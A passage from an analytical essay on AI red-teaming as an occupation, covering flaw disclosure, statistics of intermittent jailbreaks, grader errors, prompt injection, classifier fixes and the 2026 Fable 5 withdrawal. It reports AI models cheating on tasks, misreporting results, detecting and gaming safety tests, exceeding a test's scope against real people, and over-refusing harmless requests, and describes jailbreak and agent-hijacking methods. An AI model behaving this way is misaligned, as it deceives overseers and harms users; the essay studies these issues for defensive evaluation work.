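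The missing policy could state an acceptable error rate. If a model may miss one case in a hundred, for example, an attacker who pushes the rate higher by feeding it rare inputs has violated the policy. Spring and colleagues considered this option but warned that security analysts can find such policies hard to reason about.

### Flaws and adjudicators

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) bases a disclosure process on written expectations. It replaces "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's stated "intent and scope". The intent is what the developer says the model is for, and the scope is the limits of what it should handle, including known problems the developer does not expect to fix soon. Both go into a model card, a document that describes the model for its users. A flaw does not need an attacker. For example,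 an image generator that shows demographic bias has a flaw if its developer promised it was free of such bias.

One of Cattell and colleagues' sample cards, for a program that detects malware, gives a false negative rate of 0.1, meaning that the program misses one malicious file in ten. Because the developer has disclosed this rate, a customer who reports a single missed file has not shown a flaw, but one who reports an easy way to get any malicious file past the detector probably has, unless the card lists that method as a known problem. Other failures are unacceptable even once, and Cattell and colleagues concede that deciding where a failure falls between these extremes takes case-by-case judgement.

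In their process, the finder submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks the samples and decides whether they contradict the card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who may examine confidential data the finder cannot see. The panel can also take up failures in uses the developer never planned for, if those uses have become common. Cattell and colleagues planned to try the process at DEF CON in 2024.

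The weakness is that developers write the cards, and a model whose card promises very little can hardly have a flaw. One sample statement of scope reads "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope". The provision for common uses would limit this problem, but only if developers let a panel add to what their cards promise.

The scheme would also change the tester's job. Webber had to show that his attack on Ally worked. Someone reporting a flaw to this panel would also have to show that the behaviour broke a promise, and sometimes that the samples were representative rather than a few unlucky answers. Testers would need some skill in statistics and argument, and the panel would work more like a tribunal than a laboratory.

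Cattell and colleagues wanted a dedicated process, but they admired coordinated disclosure and took most of the steps from it. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, went further and declared that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". They count seven differences, some of which are missing from the earlier lists. Companies keep their models and data secret, so outsiders often cannot reproduce an attack. Almost all models share the same known weaknesses, so defenders learn little from a list of them and would learn more from records of which ones attackers actually use. Like the severity of a jailbreak, the importance of an error depends on the product. Confusing red with green matters far more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout.

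Bieringer and colleagues propose remedies that are milder than their slogan. They want companies to identify the exact version of each model, trace its components, and share harmful prompts in batches so that developers have time to prepare. Security teams would recognise most of these practices, so it is hard to see why adapting security methods to AI must fail.

### Harm without an attacker

Another objection is that security's procedures leave out problems such as fairness. It is often called sociotechnical because it treats a model and the people around it as one system. Spring and colleagues excluded fairness from their thought experiment, but these critics consider it one of the main things to test. Some participants in the 2022 workshop already thought that AI vulnerabilities resembled biased algorithms more than software vulnerabilities in some important respects.

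In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) sorted 104 early research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks by whether people agree about the risk. They called a risk "dissentive" if people dispute its definition or seriousness. Hate speech is one example, and so are instructions for building a bomb, since related information is on Wikipedia. They called a risk "consentive" if they thought everyone would reject it in any setting, such as a model leaking private information. They found that 69 papers dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones.

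Feffer and colleagues thought this was the wrong balance, partly because efforts to prevent disputed harms had made models refuse harmless requests, such as one for information about buying a can of Coke. They also asked whose values decide what a model may say, and pointed to a test of how well models conform to Chinese values. Even the risks they considered settled can depend on the setting. For example, they counted writing phishing messages as a settled risk, but a company that trains its staff to recognise phishing needs examples.

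If testers spend much of their time on disputed risks, their findings will be partly judgements about values. Self-taught hackers were taken seriously because others could check their findings. With an AI model, a second tester can confirm the answer by running the same prompt and still disagree that anything has gone wrong.

Some harms do not show up in tests of a single model. Feffer and colleagues mention AI's environmental impact and "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes about the same people. Anusha Sinha, one of Feffer's co-authors, later argued that AI red-teaming belongs within security, so someone can accept much of this criticism without wanting a separate field.

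*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes starting red-teaming before there is a model to test. It divides a system's life into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and gives the red team questions to ask at each. At the first stage, the team asks whether the problem needs AI. At the last, it looks for problems that could arise as users move to a replacement. The team would include ethicists and policy experts as well as technical staff. The paper urges AI red teams to learn from security's decades of experience, but concedes that the assumption that its practices will transfer "may not hold".

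This is a good account of how AI systems go wrong, but it would be a poor basis for an occupation. The paper presents red-teaming as a way of thinking that managers and lawyers can use too. In Abbott's theory, an occupation gains jurisdiction by claiming a specific class of problems, and "whatever might go wrong with AI" is too broad a claim to defend against the lawyers, auditors and product managers who already handle parts of it. Security's narrow definition excludes real harms, but it let testers explain their job to clients.

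### From the flaw to the occupation

Most of these writers wrote about procedures and said little about careers. Using their lists of differences to make a prediction about AI red-teaming requires three claims: that model failures have some property that software vulnerabilities mostly lack, that this property changes the work of testing, and that the changed work will produce a different kind of occupation from the one that grew up around software.

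Lohn and Hoffman came closest to making all three. They began with flaws that vendors cannot fully patch, which would leave customers to weigh the risks themselves and trade performance against security. That would take more red-teaming and less routine scanning, so organisations might need larger security teams. Spring and colleagues argued that unfamiliar flaws call for new skills and therefore a specialist response team, while Musser and colleagues argued for giving security teams extra training. All of them saw a difference in the flaws but kept the work within security, so even a large difference does not by itself call for a new profession.

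Flaws that are hard to patch can shift responsibility to users or make them more dependent on the developer. Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility to pass from vendors to users, partly because they had in mind systems that adapt to each user. But users can change very little about a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, so such a flaw may leave them more dependent on the developer than before.

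The argument in its current form rests on four properties of model failures: they happen only some of the time, developers often cannot remove them, judging them may take a biologist or a chemist, and usually only the developer can correct them. Some software flaws share these properties, so the evidence has to show how common each one is in AI, not just that it exists. The argument also needs evidence that these properties change the work of testing, which is fairly easy to check by looking at what testers do. If the argument is right, testers should, for example, be running the same attack many times and reporting a rate, or waiting for a specialist to tell them whether they have found anything.

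The argument is weakest where it moves from claims about the work to claims about the occupation, and this step needs evidence from other occupations as well as from AI. Actuaries deal in probabilities and doctors treat many conditions they cannot cure, yet both belong to strong professions. Uncertain or permanent failures should therefore not prevent a profession from forming, though they may change what its members sell. The other two properties look more threatening, because an occupation that needs a chemist to identify a failure and a developer to fix it has little left to claim as its own.

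## Whether failures that occur only some of the time can be reported and certified

Wordfence confirmed the flaw in Ally by running Drew Webber's demonstration. A developer who tries a reported jailbreak, however, may see the model refuse even if the report is accurate. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne told CSO Online that the same attack might work 1, 10 or 90 times in 100 attempts. Testers therefore have to find out whether a model can fail, how often, and under what conditions.

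### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn. Suppose that after a dangerous request, the first token of the answer has a 98% chance of beginning a refusal and a 2% chance of being "Sure". About one in 50 users who send that request will get an answer that begins with "Sure", and because each token depends on the ones before it, the model may then go on to help.

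Context also affects how likely a failure is. A model's input includes the deployer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents the product has fetched, so two people who type the same sentence into two products give the model different inputs. Developers can also update a model without announcing it. If a jailbreak worked last week and fails today, the tester cannot easily tell whether the developer fixed it, an unrelated update stopped it from working, or it failed by chance.

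Someone who reports an intermittent failure has to record the model's version, its settings and everything in its context. They also have to say how many attempts they made, how many produced the failure and how they decided which answers counted as failures.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all come to nothing is (1-p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1-(1-p)^k. For Sherrets's three attacks, this gives:

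| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Chance of success within 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |

An attacker who can easily retry will hardly notice whether an attack works 10% or 90% of the time. The difference matters more to a tester with limited time, who may try a prompt twice, see two refusals and move on.

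Failures that occur without an attacker can also be intermittent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate (21%), a team that ran the test five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such failure. Even after 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

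Test results with no failures are harder to interpret. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in 300 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million such requests. The upper bound falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure.

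Checking a fix also takes many attempts. To show that a change cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 430 trials of each version, old and new. Showing a cut from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 trials of each. These figures assume the usual statistical standards, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

A model that fails only some of the time could, in principle, be certified. Buyers of manufactured goods have accepted whole batches based on a sample since the 1920s, and a certificate for a model could similarly state a maximum failure rate for one kind of request to one version. But that rate holds only if the tested requests are a random sample of the ones the model will receive. Unlike someone using a batch of bolts, an attacker looks for the weakest point, trying many prompts and keeping the one that works. A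 certified average failure rate of 1% gives little protection against someone who has found a prompt that works half the time.

### Forecasting what a small test misses

Developers cannot run a billion test queries before each release, so some have tried to extrapolate from smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, observed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a refused query still provides information. Every query has what they call an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. This might be one in a million for most queries in a test and one in 500 for the worst. A tester who samples one answer to each query will probably see only refusals, but can estimate the probabilities by sampling many answers to each or by using the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

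The highest probability among 1,000 queries is a rough estimate for a one-in-1,000 query, and the tenth-highest is a rough estimate for a one-in-100 query. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, -log(-log p). They found that the top scores rise roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. They forecast by drawing a line through the ten highest scores and extending it, say from 1,000 queries to 100,000.

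They tested this with queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each substance so that they could compare the forecasts with the actual results. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The dangerous error is a forecast that is too low, which happened 34% of the time when they forecast the worst query, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

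The researchers also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is especially likely to produce the behaviour. If each query has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so, for example, 300,000 queries have a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is too loose for most certificates, but it could help a developer decide whether to release a model, since it is enough to distinguish a failure expected every few years from one expected every day. The conditions also favoured accurate forecasts, because the simulated attackers did not adapt after refusals and the later queries came from the same source as the earlier ones. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence, although a harmful answer can take many forms. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas popular models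 handle billions of queries a day.

Developers can also look for rare failures afterwards, by searching records of what their models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The first stage of that scan found no sign of internet access in 98% of the transcripts, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a failure rate.

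### Success rates that measure different things

Researchers often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one jailbreak is more effective than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and four Microsoft colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are meaningless. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment to three-year survival under the old one.

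The inventors of one jailbreak reported that it worked for 89% of harmful requests to a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, while a leading rival worked for 31%. But the rival had only one answer per request, while the new method had 392, eight at each of 49 settings, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of working at least once.

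Chouldechova and colleagues reran a version of the experiment to test the effect of the settings themselves. The success rate for single attempts stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of 49 attempts would work rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

A tester who reports only the average failure rate could therefore call two models equally safe when an attacker can get far more out of one than the other. For example, two models could each fail 1% of the time across 100 harmful requests. The first always answers one of the requests and never answers the other 99, while the second has a 1% chance of answering any request on each attempt. After 100 attempts at every request, an attacker will have an answer to one request from the first model and to about 63 from the second.

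Repetition alone is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one successful answer to 83% of them. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model, also with about 50 attempts each, and the best scored 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but someone selling a jailbreak should show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

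Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. A high attack success rate on such a list may mean that the model is sensibly answering harmless requests.

### Errors in the grading

Few teams can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so they usually have a grader program, often another language model, decide which ones are failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the grader's mistakes can make equally safe models appear to have different failure rates. Suppose two models each give 100 answers, of which 50 are harmful, and the grader classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it flags 38 harmful answers and 8 harmless ones, for a reported failure rate of 46%. For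 the second, it flags 45 harmful answers and 15 harmless ones, for a rate of 60%.

Researchers whom Chouldechova and colleagues cite found that their graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of behaving safely for harm, which rarely happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's errors separately for each model and each attack, then correcting for those errors where they differ.

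Grading errors do the most damage when failures are rare. If 10 answers in 1,000 are harmful, a grader that catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the harmless ones will report about 30 failures, and two-thirds of them will be mistakes. Someone then has to read the flagged answers, and people make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming the runs in which a grader had flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on a task, and concluding from the model's explanations that the grader had a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had misreported some of the numbers in its own code.

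Security testers can often check their findings more easily than AI red-teamers can. XBOW's AI tool for penetration testing reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, attributes this to verifying each finding with ordinary deterministic checks instead of trusting a language model. Some model failures can be checked the same way. If a prompt injection is supposed to make an assistant forward an email, a few lines of code can check whether the email was sent. Such code can't decide whether a joke is hateful, and judging whether a recipe for a weapon would work may take a specialist.

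### When the model suspects a test

All the statistics so far assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. That is becoming harder to assume, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on its testing of new models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

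A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. In the worst case, though, only the 4% of runs in which it doesn't consider this resemble real use. Then only 12 of 300 clean runs count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 22%. Running more tests of the same kind would help only to the extent that the model sometimes fails to suspect a test. If it always suspects one, more runs will only make the estimate of its behavior in tests more precise.

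It is still unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In a small experiment, peralice gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53%, down from 57%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

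*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps tended to be those that most often misstated the test's purpose. Testers therefore can't just add a safety margin on the assumption that tests make a model look safer than it is in use.

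Developers could help by publishing their own estimates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), examines the company's safety report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts from its automated audits, these tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema found almost nothing in the report about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

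The problem also affects Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a lab called Neo Research found test awareness in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

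In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning says it is in a simulation. They replayed the July incident in simulation and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. In the original incident, those people were real. The advice seems right, and it means that test awareness weakens a clean result more than a bad one.

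### Intermittent flaws in ordinary software

Security people could reply that they have dealt with unreliable failures for decades. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. For example, if two withdrawals from one bank account arrive almost simultaneously, the program may check the balance for both before it deducts either, and the customer can take out the same money twice. An attacker may need hundreds of attempts to get the timing right. Some attacks on a program's memory work only when the data is in the right place, and crash the program otherwise. Testers also use fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to find ones that crash it.

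Even test awareness has a precedent, since some malicious software does nothing harmful when it detects an analyst's isolated test machine. A clean penetration test shows that competent people looked for an agreed number of days and found nothing serious, not that the system is secure. This is partly why schemes such as CHECK assess the testers. An AI red team could offer a client the same assurance as a penetration test.

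Sinha and colleagues accept that security testers would need new methods for AI, and recommend randomised tests, varied conditions and frameworks for finding rare failures. They also acknowledge that finding out why an AI model failed is often difficult.

Much of the remaining difference between software and model failures comes from whether testers can find the cause. A race condition produces failures only some of the time, but the flaw that causes them is always in the code. Once a programmer has found the two conflicting operations, she can make one wait for the other, and a colleague can read the change and see why it works, so nobody needs to run 430 trials of each version. A crash found by fuzzing often becomes fully repeatable once the tester has saved the input that caused it. In software, the fact that a failure is intermittent mostly just makes its cause harder to find. Testers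 can seldom identify the cause of a model failure, so how often it occurs is a large part of the finding.

Intermittent failures can be reported without much trouble if the finder keeps careful records. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time can go through something close to the usual routine for security vulnerabilities, because a developer will almost certainly see it work within two attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible, because one good example is enough for that. Certification is harder. A certificate would have to claim that a model is safe enough, that it is safer than a competitor's or that a fix has worked, and intermittent failures make those claims difficult to support.

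People who make such claims for a living would need to know how to draw a sample, how many trials a question requires and how to measure a grader's mistakes. They would also have to build tests that a model cannot easily tell from real use. Thinking of a clever prompt would still be useful, but only as the start of the work. The public red-teaming event at DEF CON has already moved in this direction. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes the 2024 event, which simulated a realistic evaluation, as "less flashy and more procedural" than the 2023 contest. Skill in measurement could give AI red-teamers the kind of abstract knowledge that Abbott thought a profession needs. But statisticians already have most of this knowledge, and developers might find it quicker to teach them about jailbreaks than to train hackers in statistics.

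## Whether a model failure can be fixed

The placeholder that fixed Ally works because a database can keep commands apart from data. Programmers call a query with such a placeholder a parameterised query. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, and that security people wrongly expect one because its name resembles SQL injection.

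A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single sequence of tokens. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. Nothing inside the model marks the recruiter's instructions as commands and the candidate's CV as material to read. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour their instructions or by labelling outside text as data. But the model can still mistake data for an instruction, whereas a database running a parameterised query cannot.

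He therefore doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection completely. He warns buyers about products that claim to do so, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He is more pessimistic than Microsoft's red team, which expected prompt injection to become manageable, as the buffer overflow did. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection because the defences against both keep data separate from instructions.

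Jailbreaks have a different cause, since the person giving the instructions is a legitimate user. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that better examples help a model tell these requests apart more accurately, but that no model gets every case right. An attacker who keeps trying can expect to find a request that the model should refuse but answers.

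### What a developer can change

The most thorough option is to retrain the model on corrected data. OpenAI declined to do this for a bug in GPT-3 because of the cost. Developers replace their models every few months, but old jailbreaks often work on the new ones. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI, tried its known jailbreaks on three successive Claude models. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. The drop may also be due more to Fable 5's classifiers than to its training.

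A developer can instead give an existing model a short round of extra training on examples of dangerous requests and suitable refusals. This costs much less than training a new model. But the model may then refuse harmless requests that resemble the examples, and it may still answer dangerous requests that are rephrased.

Adding a classifier leaves the model unchanged but takes computing power on every request. Anthropic's first published system increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less. A simple program monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more computing power. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests.

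Developers can retune a classifier without changing the model, though this can still take weeks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff loosened the classifier over several weeks. They rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The August update cut the biology questions going to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still would not answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for research.

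Restricting access is the fastest measure, since a developer can close an account or withdraw a model within hours. But legitimate users lose access too, and outsiders may get around the restriction. Anthropic offered its Mythos models only to vetted organisations, but outsiders gained access to one in April 2026 using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

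Finally, the developer or a deployer can limit what the product around the model is allowed to do. David C prefers this approach for prompt injection, and passes on the rule that a model processing material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would have no access to tools that the stranger should not use. The assistant would be less useful, but ordinary code would enforce the limit even when an injection succeeded. The rule does not help when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, because the harm comes from the answer itself.

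### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the American government raised the question of what counts as fixing a jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which the company says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 came with classifiers meant to block requests for such work and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also warned that no model was likely to be fully resistant to jailbreaks.

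Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

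The administration says it asked for a fix and did not get one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He said Amodei declined and the government then acted "reluctantly". An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. Another official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough, given the expectations set before the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

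People close to Anthropic say it never refused to fix anything. By their account, the government knew about the release in advance and did not object. Officials then called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every leading developer from releasing anything new.

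The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the two models, including people in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

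The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak gave an attacker. Sacks described it as a way through the barrier between a consumer product and a cyberweapon, which he thought was serious almost by definition. Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with less capable models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

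Anthropic ran those tests itself and chose who saw the report, but its claim is specific, and anyone with the report could check it. The claim covers one finding, and officials may have had other concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, amid concern about who had access to Mythos. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

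### What the new classifier did

After talks in Washington, the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

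The work took about two weeks, not much longer than the ten days Elementor needed to patch Ally once it had the details. Elementor's patch closed that route into the database completely, and site owners had no reason to notice it. Anthropic's figure of 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. If the remaining 1% were useful to an attacker, 100 attempts would probably be enough to get something useful, but Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, so some routine coding and debugging went to Opus 4.8 instead.

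Those harmless requests fall into what Anthropic calls a safety margin, the requests that a developer blocks even though it thinks they are probably harmless. A classifier cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so its developer has to decide which mistakes to prefer. Blocking only the requests that look clearly dangerous lets some dangerous ones through, while a wider margin stops more of them but turns away more people with innocent questions. Even before the dispute, Anthropic had made Fable 5's margin wider than any earlier model's.

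After restoring the model, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers were meant to stop. It intended to block all penetration testing and red-teaming until it could identify legitimate testers. It expected to allow many requests to find vulnerabilities that other tools could already find, but still blocked a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin. Anthropic believed Amazon's jailbreak had only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. If so, the company spent two weeks getting better at blocking requests it did not consider dangerous.

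Much of the argument in June was about what would count as a fix. "Fix it or withdraw it" is a normal demand of a software company, and Sacks wrote that the administration thought the problem "should be easily resolved". According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many experts in AI security say no known method can provide them. Anthropic could do something about this jailbreak, as the officials said, but it was right that it could not promise there would be no others. When the government lifted the controls, it accepted stronger safeguards and more supervision for a model that people could probably still jailbreak.

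### Fixed within one business day

OpenAI seems to have had a much easier time in July 2025, when a team at CAISI was testing ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the team found two new security vulnerabilities, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent itself, and the full sequence worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

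OpenAI does not say what it changed, but it probably changed the software. It describes the two vulnerabilities as traditional ones, which programmers patch routinely, and one day is little time to retrain a model and check the result. The attack needed every step to work, so repairing either vulnerability could have stopped it without making the agent any harder to hijack. The weakness in the model certainly remained. Five months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated red team that kept searching for new attacks on the company's browser agent so that OpenAI could patch them before attackers used them.

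A later case followed a similar timetable. In 2026 the security firm Zenity found that an attacker could set up an agent that worked unseen, using connections the victim had authorised. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI learned of the flaw on 4 June and fixed it by 8 June. This too looks like a flaw in how the product granted permissions, though SecurityWeek's account doesn't make that certain.

OpenAI used both kinds of fix in one project with AISI. From May to August 2025, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration errors in the product that let harmful material in or out without moderation, and OpenAI corrected them. Others led it to change how it enforced its policies. For the rest, OpenAI trained its classifiers further and measured them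 against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks near the end of the project, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many alarms, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

An AI red-teamer may therefore report some flaws that the developer can remove quickly and others that it can only make harder to exploit. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the whole product, which supports Sinha and colleagues' view that the model and software should be tested together.

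### Spectre and BGP

Sinha and colleagues give two good examples of security flaws without a patch, Spectre and BGP. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. Spectre attacks use the traces this leaves to read private data. Manufacturers could not simply remove the prediction, because processors owe much of their speed to it. BGP is the protocol networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. Networks originally accepted these announcements without checking them, so a network that makes a false announcement can attract traffic meant for another. Engineers have since developed checks, but these work well only if thousands of independently run networks adopt them.

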